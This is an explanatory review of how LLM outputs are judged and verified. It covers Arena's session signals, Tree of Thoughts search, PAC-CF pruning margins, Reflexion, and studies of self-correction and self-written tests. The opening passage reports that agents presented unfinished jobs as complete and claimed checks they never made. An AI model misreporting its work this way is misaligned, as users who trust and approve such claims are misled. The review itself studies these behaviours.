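A model's score on each signal is the average result in its sessions minus the average for a baseline mix of models. If users mark 62% of its tasks as successes and the baseline is 57%, its score is +5 points. Because models are assigned at random, the difference isn't due to some models getting easier tasks.

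Software can detect the failed commands and missing tools, while the other three signals depend on the user's reaction, which can also be mistaken. Arena found that agents sometimes presented a job as complete when part of it was unfinished. In its October 2026 study of 90,000 sessions, models claimed to have made checks that they never made. A user who believes such a claim may well press the approve button.

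## Tree of Thoughts: judging partial solutions

The judge in a tree search scores unfinished answers, unlike Arena's voters, who compare finished ones. The best-known tree search for language models comes from *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

The main test in Tree of Thoughts was the Game of 24. The player must make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A short program can solve any such puzzle by trying every combination, so the game only matters as a test of how language models search. It is hard for a model that writes its answer from left to right, because later steps can't make up for a bad first one. For example, starting with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. About 60% of GPT-4's ordinary step-by-step attempts had already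 failed after the first equation.

### Four design choices

Tree of Thoughts leaves its user four decisions, one of which is what counts as a step, or "thought". A step should be small enough for the model to suggest several good alternatives, but large enough for a judge to tell whether it helps. In the Game of 24 a step is one equation, in a crossword it is one word, and in a writing task it is a plan for the whole passage.

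The user also decides how the model proposes steps. For long steps such as plans, the model answers the same prompt several times, and its answers differ enough to be useful. Short steps generated this way would often be identical, so the prompt asks for several different ones in a single reply.

The judge then assesses the states that these steps lead to. It can rate each state separately, with a number or a label, or compare several states and vote for the most promising.

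Tree of Thoughts uses either breadth-first or depth-first search. Breadth-first search extends all its states one level at a time and keeps only the best few at each level. Depth-first search follows the most promising line until it is complete or the judge rates it hopeless, then returns to the previous state and tries the next option. Yao and colleagues left more advanced procedures, such as Monte Carlo tree search, to later work.

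Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes the method in terms of heuristic search, an older field that calls a state's estimated value a heuristic. Search programs have used heuristics for decades. Programmers wrote the chess computer Deep Blue's heuristic by hand, while the Go program AlphaGo learned its own. Tree of Thoughts gets its heuristic by prompting a language model, which takes no programming or training for a new task.

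### One game, level by level

Breadth-first search starts with the puzzle as its only state. At each level, the model proposes next steps from every kept state, the judge scores all the new states, and the search keeps the b best. The Game of 24 takes three levels because each equation replaces two numbers with one. At the end, the model combines the equations of the best remaining state into a single expression.

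The judge labels each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can try a few combinations and find that 5, 5 and 14 are "sure" because they add up to 24. It can also use common sense about size to rule out 1, 2 and 3, which are too small to reach 24. It labels everything else "maybe". GPT-4 judged each state three times, so the total depends less on any one verdict.

The table below follows the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 with b = 2. The verdicts and the points (20 for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible") are invented.

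| Level | Step | Numbers left | Three verdicts | Points | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 41 | yes |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 22 | yes |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | no |
| 1 | 9 × 13 = 117 | 4, 10, 117 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | no |
| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6, from 4, 4, 10 | 4, 6 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
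| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8, from 4, 4, 10 | 8, 10 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | no |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4, from 6, 9, 13 | 4, 6 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 2 | 6 + 9 = 15, from 6, 9, 13 | 13, 15 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 | no |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |

The judge was right about every state it discarded here, but it kept the same pair, 4 and 6, twice at the second level, and the duplicate wasted a place. Real searches are larger. If the search keeps five states and the model proposes eight steps from each, the next level has 40 new states and needs 120 verdicts, three for each state.

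### Results and their cost

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles, ranked 901st to 1,000th of 1,362 by how long people took to solve them. GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. Taking the most common answer from 100 such attempts raised this to 9%. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one state per level and 74% when it kept five.

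The usually quoted figures, 4% for chain-of-thought and 74% for tree search, come from methods that used very different amounts of computation. GPT-4 wrote about 67 tokens in one chain-of-thought attempt and about 5,500 in one tree search, roughly 80 times as many. A fairer comparison gives chain-of-thought 100 attempts, about 6,700 tokens in all, and counts the puzzle as solved if any attempt is correct. This is a realistic method for the Game of 24 because a program can check each answer. It solved 49% of the puzzles, still 25 percentage points below tree search.

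Search also cost more, at $0.74 per puzzle compared with $0.47 for the 100 attempts. The $0.74 doesn't match the paper's token counts. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, so the listed 1,400 tokens read and 5,500 written would have cost only $0.37. The paper's other costs fit these prices. The search probably read about 14,000 tokens, which is plausible for a method that sends many short requests to a judge.

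Later models from OpenAI showed the same pattern. In *MDToC* (2025), Tree of Thoughts solved 56% of puzzles with GPT-4o-mini and 88% with GPT-4o, while chain-of-thought solved 3% and 9%. Tree of Thoughts helped much less on tasks that GPT-4 could already do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a simple version of it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90%.

### Voting on plans

For creative writing, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. Labels such as "sure" make little sense for this task, because no plan guarantees a coherent passage and hardly any plan rules one out. Comparing plans is easier, so GPT-4 wrote five and voted five times on which was the most promising. It then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again.

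On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4 gave the Tree of Thoughts passages an average of 7.56 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for passages written from a single plan. This comparison is partly circular, because GPT-4 also chose the Tree of Thoughts passages. Some of the paper's authors compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred Tree of Thoughts in 41 pairs and the single plan in 21, and found the other 38 about equally coherent.

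Search may not have been necessary for this gain. When GPT-4 wrote a passage without a plan and then revised it up to five times, the passage's score rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the score for Tree of Thoughts. Revising the Tree of Thoughts passages raised their score to 7.91.

### Crosswords with and without pruning

Crosswords need a deeper search, up to ten steps deep. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search on 20 crosswords, each with five words across and five down. After each new word, the judge assessed every remaining clue against the letters already in place. If it judged that no word could fit one of the clues, the search pruned that state and backtracked. The search stopped after 100 steps in total and returned the deepest state it had reached.

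| Method | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

Pruning helped overall, because the search didn't spend its 100 steps on hopeless grids. But the judge sometimes rejected correct words. For example, GPT-4 treated the correct answer "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

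The last column overstates the benefit of pruning. The search without pruning reached the full solution to four puzzles, but submitted only one of them because the rule was to submit the deepest state. The search with pruning couldn't solve three of those four within 100 steps. If both versions had always submitted their best state, the search with pruning would have led by seven puzzles to four instead of four to one. With only 20 puzzles, that is weak evidence for pruning, and the difference in correct words is more convincing.

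### Generator or judge?

A stronger model improves Tree of Thoughts by proposing better steps and judging them better. Yao and colleagues measured these effects separately by using different models to generate and judge steps. In the Game of 24, GPT-3.5 solved 19% of puzzles when it did both. Success rose to 31% when GPT-4 took over only the judging, and to 64% when it took over only the generating, not far below the 74% for GPT-4 in both roles.

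*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined this more systematically with open-weight models. The table shows success rates in the Game of 24 for generators with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Generator | Chain-of-thought, no search | 2B judge | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70B | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

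Replacing the 8B judge with the 70B one made almost no difference, while replacing the generator raised success about 18-fold. The generator also mattered more than the judge on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The 70B generator solved 52% of them with either judge, while the 8B generator solved about 21%. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models do better in Tree of Thoughts mainly because they propose better steps. They recommend pairing a large generator with a small judge.

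The table shows a limit to this recommendation. With the 2B judge, the 70B generator did no better than without search. The paper's text says that changing the judge never improved success in the Game of 24 by more than 13%, but going from the 2B judge to the 70B one added 23 points. A judge therefore has to reach some minimum quality, after which making it larger may add little.

A larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that 8B and 70B models were about equally accurate as judges. They also used the known solutions to simulate judges of chosen accuracy. Success rose steadily with the simulated judge's accuracy, and it rose most with the 70B generator. This large effect of accuracy is compatible with the earlier finding by Chen, White and colleagues that tree search needs a judge with about 90% accuracy to beat reranking.

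Part of the 8B generator's failure came after the search, when the model has to combine the three equations into one expression. Smaller models often copied an example from the prompt instead. A few lines of code could combine the equations, which might have narrowed the gap between generators. The 8B model would probably still have lost, because it also proposed fewer useful steps.

### What a wrong score costs

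If a judge scores a good state too low, a search that keeps rejected states in reserve can still return to it later. But if the search deletes rejected states, one such mistake can prevent it from solving the puzzle.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-CF*, illustrate this with the puzzle 4, 7, 8, 8. They suppose that the judge scores three first steps out of 100, and that each score is already an average of several:

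| First step | Numbers left | Judge's score | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | no |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 2, 7, 8 | 80 | no |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 76 | yes |

Checking every combination confirms the last column. The numbers 7, 8 and 12 can make 27 and 28, and 2, 7 and 8 can make 22 and 23, but neither set can make 24. The numbers 1, 4 and 7 can, since 4 × (7 − 1) = 24. The judge's mistake is understandable, because the scores are close together and the near misses make the first two states look promising. But a search that keeps only the top two states discards the only one of the three that leads to a solution, and cannot recover it later.

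The risk of discarding the path to a solution grows with depth. If only one state at each level leads to a solution and the search keeps it 90% of the time, the search still has a path to the solution 73% of the time after three levels and only 35% of the time after ten.

*LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) compared search methods on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target and the count of numbers vary. GPT-4o generated and judged the partial solutions. Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts, which discards some of them along the way, solved 82% of puzzles with three numbers, 9% with five and none with seven. Best-first search, which keeps them all and always continues from the highest-scoring one anywhere in the tree, solved 100%, 49% and 11%. Herr and colleagues attribute the gap to breadth-first search's lack of backtracking. Another likely cause is that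 best-first search could continue until its budget ran out, while breadth-first search stops after a fixed number of levels.

### Why repeated scoring may not help

Averaging a judge's repeated scores removes noise but not bias, so its ranking can still be wrong. Qian and colleagues tested this on 24 route-planning problems, where the goal is to find the shortest tour of 50 cities. They calculated the best tour exactly, so they knew the right next city at each point. A small judge, Ministral-3-14B, then scored eight candidates for the next city. The researchers were most interested in "conflict" points, where the right city isn't the nearest one.

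At these points, averaging 16 scores per city instead of using one reduced the gap between the right city and the highest-scoring one from 20.5 points to 12.3, but the right city's average rank stayed at 5.11 out of eight. Keeping only the top four cities would have removed the right one 64% of the time, and keeping the top six would have removed it 39% of the time.

These numbers are worse than random guessing. If the eight cities were ranked at random, the right one would have an average rank of 4.5. Keeping four at random would discard it 50% of the time, and keeping six would discard it 25% of the time. Even at ordinary points, the judge did only about as well as chance, with an average rank of 4.58. The test shows that repeating the judgment can't fix a judge with no useful knowledge of the task. It is weaker evidence about judges that are usually right but have a few consistent biases,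 which are more common in practice.

### When a deletion is safe

Qian and colleagues calculate how far a state must trail another before a search can safely delete it. They consider a judge whose average score may differ from a state's true value by up to L points in either direction, however many times it scores the state. Even after enough scores that random variation no longer matters, this bias could put one of two equally good states ahead by 2L. A careful search therefore deletes the lower-scoring state only if it trails by more than 2L + ε, where ε is a small loss that the user is willing to accept.

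Bias can also hide a real difference. If the judge scores the better state L too low and the worse one L too high, a true gap of Δ appears as only Δ − 2L. The search is certain to be able to delete the worse state only if

Δ − 2L > 2L + ε, or Δ > 4L + ε.

If a judge may be wrong by 5 points and the tolerance is 2, the rule is guaranteed to be able to delete the worse of two states only when their true values differ by more than 22 points. With smaller gaps, more scoring may not be enough. For example, the judge could give states worth 60 and 52 the same average score of 56, and no number of repetitions would separate them. When the gap is between 10 and 22 points (2L and 4L + ε), it may be possible to tell the states apart, but the rule is not guaranteed to be able to delete the worse one.

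This condition is hard for model judges to meet. In the 4, 7, 8, 8 example, if a state that can't reach 24 deserves a score of 0, a judge that gives it 82 has a bias of at least 82 points. Four times that is 328, more than any gap on a 100-point scale. Even if a judge were never wrong by more than 25 points, the bound could never show that a deletion was safe. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why deletion is risky than for deciding when to delete.

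### A margin from past searches

PAC-CF, the method that Qian and colleagues propose, doesn't try to estimate L. Instead it measures how far good states have trailed in past searches, in these steps:

1. Run the original search on practice tasks and record every score.
2. Use a verifier afterwards to find out which states led to a correct solution.
3. At each point where at least one such state existed, note how many points the best of them was behind the leader. Keep the largest of these gaps for each task.
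4. Sort the gaps from 60 tasks and take the 58th smallest as the margin.
5. In new searches, delete only the states that trail the leader by more than the margin.

In the example, the solvable state is 6 points behind, so any margin of at least 6 keeps it. If a new task resembles the practice tasks, a margin equal to the 58th smallest of the 60 gaps would, in at least 95% of cases, keep a good state at every point where the original search had one. This guarantee comes from the same conformal method that Kargi and Salinas apply to leaderboard ratings.

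The margins were wide, ranging from 20 to 50 points in the Game of 24, depending on the search procedure. When Qian and colleagues applied them to recorded searches, the rule deleted only about 5% to 13% of states. It worked well for one procedure, deleting 8% of all states but under 2% of those that led to a solution. For another, it deleted nearly the same share of all states (12.9%) as of those that led to a solution (12.3%), and for a third it deleted solvable states more often than average. In those two cases, a very low score from the judge was hardly any evidence that a state was hopeless.

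Qian and colleagues tested the method on the Game of 24, a block-stacking task and a tool-use task, using five search procedures and limits of 100 to 500 model requests. On average, it reduced requests by 6% to 9% and tokens by 7% to 10%. The average success rate rose by about one point with a limit of 100 requests, but with limits of 300 and 500 the change was too small to distinguish from zero. On the Game of 24 alone, the success rate fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

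The largest gains came with ToolTree, a procedure that normally keeps a fixed number of states. Replacing that rule with the margin raised its average success by 4.4 points and, on tasks that finished within the limit, cut tokens by about 24%. This supports the idea that keeping a fixed number is a poor rule, because it deletes states with close scores whenever there are too many to keep. When ToolTree is excluded, the average effect on success ranged from slightly positive to slightly negative. The average effect was also close to zero with a second judge model.

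The method therefore somewhat reduces the computation that search needs, without making search much more accurate. It also needs a new margin for every combination of judge, search procedure and task type, and a verifier to label the practice runs. Its guarantee covers only the path that the original search would have taken, and the search may leave that path once the rule deletes a state. This caused little trouble at the 100-request limit, where a good state survived throughout in 97.5% of Game of 24 searches.

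### Do reasoning models still gain from it?

Current reasoning models probably gain less than GPT-4 did from a judge that picks their next step, though the evidence is indirect. Before answering, these models write out long reasoning in which they try an approach, find a mistake and go back, so they already do much of what Tree of Thoughts added to GPT-4 from outside. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the search trees in such reasoning and found that models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model, also searched more and won more at a higher effort setting.

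A search can also work without a judge. In *HyPER* (2026), a model works on several lines of reasoning at once. A program copies some of these lines so they can continue differently, and drops those where the model's token probabilities show low confidence. A vote then selects one of the finished answers. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, weighting the votes by both confidence and length gave 96.7% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for confidence alone and 90% for length alone. These figures compare only ways of voting, so they don't show how well a judge would have done.

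Sampling several complete answers helps reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that majority voting raised the model's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%. The paper suggests that Monte Carlo tree search could also help, but the improvement it reports is from voting.

If a reasoning model does search, it may do better by directing the search itself. Herr and colleagues propose a method in which the model decides at each state whether to continue or switch to the best saved alternative. With the reasoning model o3-mini, this method solved 79% of seven-number Countdown puzzles, compared with 41% for Monte Carlo tree search and 13% for best-first search. They didn't include o3-mini answering without search, so these results can't show whether it needed to search.

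Another option is to build the search into the model. *TSLM* (2026) argues that external methods such as Tree of Thoughts are less efficient and harder to combine with training because they need many separate model calls and an outside program to coordinate them.

The main evidence against this comes from *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026). Its step-by-step search, using older and smaller models that don't reason at length, clearly beat GPT-OSS-120B with majority voting on commonsense problems. But the search was designed for that kind of problem, while majority voting is a general method. The paper also found that step-by-step search is difficult to apply to reasoning models, because they tend to sketch the whole solution before writing any separate steps, so there is no clear point for the judge to intervene.

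## Reflexion: turning a verdict into written lessons

Tree of Thoughts uses a judge's verdicts only to decide which partial solutions to keep. An agent can also use a verdict to work out why an attempt failed. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes a short note after each failure and reads it before trying again.

In Reflexion, a language model called the actor attempts the whole task. An evaluator, which can be a model judge, a hand-written rule or a set of tests, then scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure. After a failure, a self-reflection model reads the score, the record of the attempt and any earlier notes, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. The actor's next prompt includes only the most recent notes, usually one to three, because models at the time could only read short prompts. The loop ends when the evaluator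 accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

Reflexion starts each attempt from the beginning, with notes from earlier attempts in the prompt. Unlike a tree search, it never compares several next steps or returns to a promising state halfway through an attempt. LATS, a later method, uses similar notes inside a tree search. The Reflexion paper calls its method "verbal reinforcement learning", but only the prompt changes, not the model's weights, so a lesson is lost once its note is no longer in the prompt.

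### One household task, two attempts

ALFWorld is a set of simulated homes that an agent explores by typing commands. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It opens the drawers one by one, then goes to desk 1, which holds a mug and a lamp. It takes the mug but overlooks the lamp, then goes to desk 2. There is no lamp there, but the agent writes that it has found one and tries twice to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

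Afterwards, the agent writes in a note that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp is on desk 1, and that it will go there first next time. On the second attempt, it goes to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The note's diagnosis is doubtful. The order of the search did little harm, and the agent's real mistakes were overlooking one lamp and inventing another. The note helped anyway because it recorded where the lamp was, and the room was the same in the second attempt. Some of Reflexion's gains in ALFWorld may therefore come from remembering a particular room, which would be less useful in a new one.

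### Where the verdicts came from

In ALFWorld, the simulator reports when a task is complete, but not when an attempt has become hopeless. Shinn and colleagues tried two ways of detecting this. In one, a model classified the attempt. In the other, a rule stopped the agent if it repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. With the rule, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, about 22 percentage points more than an agent without reflections. The agent without reflections also restarted whenever the rule stopped it, but it stopped improving after six or seven trials. This comparison is good evidence that the reflections helped in a setting where the agent can restart freely and the simulator confirms success.

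The second experiment used 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, a program told the agent whether its answer exactly matched the correct one. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when it had to search for the articles, and from 68% to 80% when it received the relevant text.

These gains depend on the answer key, even though the agent never saw it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a second attempt would fix 10 wrong answers but spoil 10 right ones. If the model retries every question, its score stays at 60. If it retries only the questions it got wrong, according to the answer key, its score rises to 70. The notes still seem to have helped, since in one comparison adding a reflection raised accuracy by 8 points more than showing the model its previous attempt. So the experiment shows that a model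 can make use of being told its answer is wrong, but not that it can detect the error itself.

Reflexion also failed to help in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its notes weren't useful. They suggest that the task required more varied searches than the agent tried.

### Tests that the model wrote itself

For programming, the model wrote up to six tests from the problem description and ran its program on them. If any failed, it wrote a reflection and revised the program. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, which is the paper's best-known result. On MBPP, another set of short problems, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

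| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed the tests | Correct programs among those that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

Shinn and colleagues explain the poor MBPP result by its false-positive rate of 16.3%, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. They define this rate as the share of programs passing the model's tests that were actually wrong. (The term more often means the share of wrong programs that pass.)

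False positives can't fully explain why accuracy fell below the baseline. If the tests accept a wrong first program, the agent submits it, but GPT-4 alone would have submitted it too. Accuracy can fall below the baseline only if the agent replaces correct programs with wrong ones, or if the two runs differ by chance. The last column of the table is therefore more relevant. It shows that 59% of the Python programs the tests rejected on MBPP were correct. On the Rust version of MBPP, accuracy rose even though the false-positive rate was about the same as in Python.

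Another experiment, on the 50 hardest Rust problems, removed one part of the method at a time. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own and 68% with both tests and reflections. Without reflections it solved 60%, and without tests only 52%, because it kept changing programs without testing whether they worked. The gain and the loss are only four problems each, but the pattern is what one would expect if reflection needs a reasonably accurate verdict.

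Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, say that Reflexion checked programs against the benchmark's hidden tests before repairing them, but the original paper describes only self-written tests. If Reflexion used the hidden tests to choose which programs to repair, the 91% would be too high. But accuracy fell on MBPP, which probably wouldn't have happened if those tests had kept Reflexion from changing any correct program.

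### The case against self-correction

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no outside verdict. One model writes a draft, then criticizes and revises it for up to four rounds. Human judges or GPT-4 often preferred the revised text. In a comparison of chatbot replies, GPT-4's revised replies scored 74.6% and its first drafts 25.4%. In mathematics, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on mathematical solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gains in mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

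In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier successes in reasoning had depended on this kind of help. They asked models to answer, review the answer and try again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, as in Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

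| Model and dataset | First answer | After correction, with the answer key | After two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

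Every score that rose when the model had the answer key fell when it didn't. Some of the gains with the key don't require reasoning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model told its answer is wrong can guess from the other four, then from the remaining three. Two guesses would find the right option half the time. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached, and GPT-4 to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached. Guessing can't explain GPT-4's gain on HotPotQA, where the answers aren't multiple choice.

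The break-even point for self-correction is easy to calculate. If a model's first answers are right with probability a, and a review fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × b

The review raises accuracy only if f / b is greater than a / (1 − a), where f is the share of wrong answers it fixes, b is the share of right answers it spoils, and a is the model's accuracy before the review. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5% on GSM8K, the review would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. A strong model therefore needs a much more reliable judge of its own work than a weak one.

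In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues also found that the original prompt for this task didn't clearly say to use all of them, though the feedback step checked for this. When they added that instruction to the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the 67% Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising these drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

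The size of the losses depended partly on how the researchers asked for a review. Some prompts told the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests there are some. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem. The evidence that self-correction didn't help these models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed them. Huang and colleagues also limited their claim to reasoning, and accepted that models may be able to correct the style or safety of their answers.

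### Replies and later evidence

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the dispute in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and largely sided with Huang and colleagues. They found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks without outside information. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, with large-scale training, or on tasks that happened to suit it, such as those with answers that split into easily checked parts. They classed Reflexion's HotPotQA result as unrealistic because it used the correct answers, but accepted the ALFWorld and programming experiments as fair uses of outside feedback. Zhou and colleagues later found that judges' written critiques did little to help generators improve their answers.

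One reply is that models can often recognize an error but don't look for it in their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If a model recovers from, for example, 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own, its "blind spot" is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without long reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the models' training data, which rarely showed writers correcting their own mistakes.

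Most of those mistakes were not the models' own, so they may have been easier to spot. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made but presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Not looking for errors is therefore only part of the problem. For most real mistakes, the models probably lacked the knowledge to notice them or needed a stronger prompt to check.

The 2026 results are more favourable, especially where answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. In their SAT problems, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. A second pass raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's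 from 97% to 100%. The models hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

On other tasks, the corrections and the new errors often nearly cancelled out. On multiple-choice questions from the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 99% of the time, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues show that Huang and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply to every task, but they don't compare a second pass with sampling more answers. That comparison matters because when Huang and colleagues gave two methods nine responses each on GSM8K, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0%, while a majority vote reached 88.2%.

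*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that stronger models correct a smaller share of their mistakes because the ones they still make are "deeper", but the sample of errors is too small to establish that the share is smaller. On 500 mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and a more accurate DeepSeek model corrected 16.7%. DeepSeek was right 94% of the time, so it made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them.

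### Reflection inside reasoning models

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much reasoning models gain from rechecking an answer they have already reached. They compared each possible answer with the next one in eight models' solutions to mathematics problems. Over 90% of these rechecks confirmed the existing answer, and mostly fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

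Reasoning models may still correct themselves often, since Kang and colleagues don't count it as reflection when a model corrects a bad step before reaching any answer. The first answer is also often right, which leaves few errors to correct. Training on examples with more reflections improved other models, mainly by making their first answers more accurate.

Written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how models correct errors. The 2026 paper *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* inserted mistakes into models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake and reached the right answer in 42.7% of cases. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did so in fewer than 6%, but in another 55% to 78% they reached the right answer with the mistake still in their written reasoning. A Reflexion-style note on what went wrong may therefore not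 describe what changes the next answer.

### Can self-written tests replace outside feedback?

Running a program gives the model information it didn't write, but if the model also wrote the test, the expected result may be wrong. Chen, Tao and colleagues compared the benchmarks' own tests with tests that models wrote. With the benchmark tests, two rounds of repair raised GPT-4o from 76.5% to 83.1% on a stricter version of MBPP. With self-written tests, repair worked poorly on HumanEval and MBPP, though it showed some promise on harder competition problems. Showing the model the values of its variables as the program ran, without saying whether the program had passed, worked better on both kinds of problem. This avoids misleading the model with a wrong expected result.

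Tests for real software are harder to write. *REAgent* (2026), a system for fixing reported bugs, counts a test as correct if it reproduces the bug and passes once the right fix is in place, and if the tests of existing behaviour also pass. Only 13% of the tests that models wrote without extra guidance were correct. The system's method raised this to between 23% and 46%. *REAgent* also reports that even imperfect tests could help with repairs.

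Strong coding agents may not depend much on the tests they write themselves. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 500 bug reports and other issues from real Python projects. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 created them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%. When the researchers told four models to write more or fewer tests, the number of solved issues changed by at most 13, which wasn't statistically significant. Agents could still run a project's existing tests, so this doesn't show that testing is useless. The new test files contained more print commands than checks of expected results, so agents often used them to see what a program was doing.

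Self-written tests are especially risky when the model has misunderstood the task, because the program and its tests may share the mistake. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by adding a false statement, such as that a list is sorted, to programming problems without changing what a correct program had to do. A model wrote 64 programs for each problem, and tests written from the same misleading description selected one. The study used reranking rather than a Reflexion loop, but a Reflexion agent would have the same problem because it stops once its program passes the tests it wrote.

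In one case, the selected program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even. A list such as 2, 3, 4 would have exposed the error, but none of the tests included one. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the false statements lowered the accuracy of the selected programs from 85.8% to 72.0%, although the 64 programs included a correct one for 84% of the problems. The share of tests that contradicted the false statement fell by 18.9 points. When the researchers removed the statement only from the prompt for writing tests, the tests missed fewer of the correct programs, which is good evidence that the shared mistake was part of the cause.

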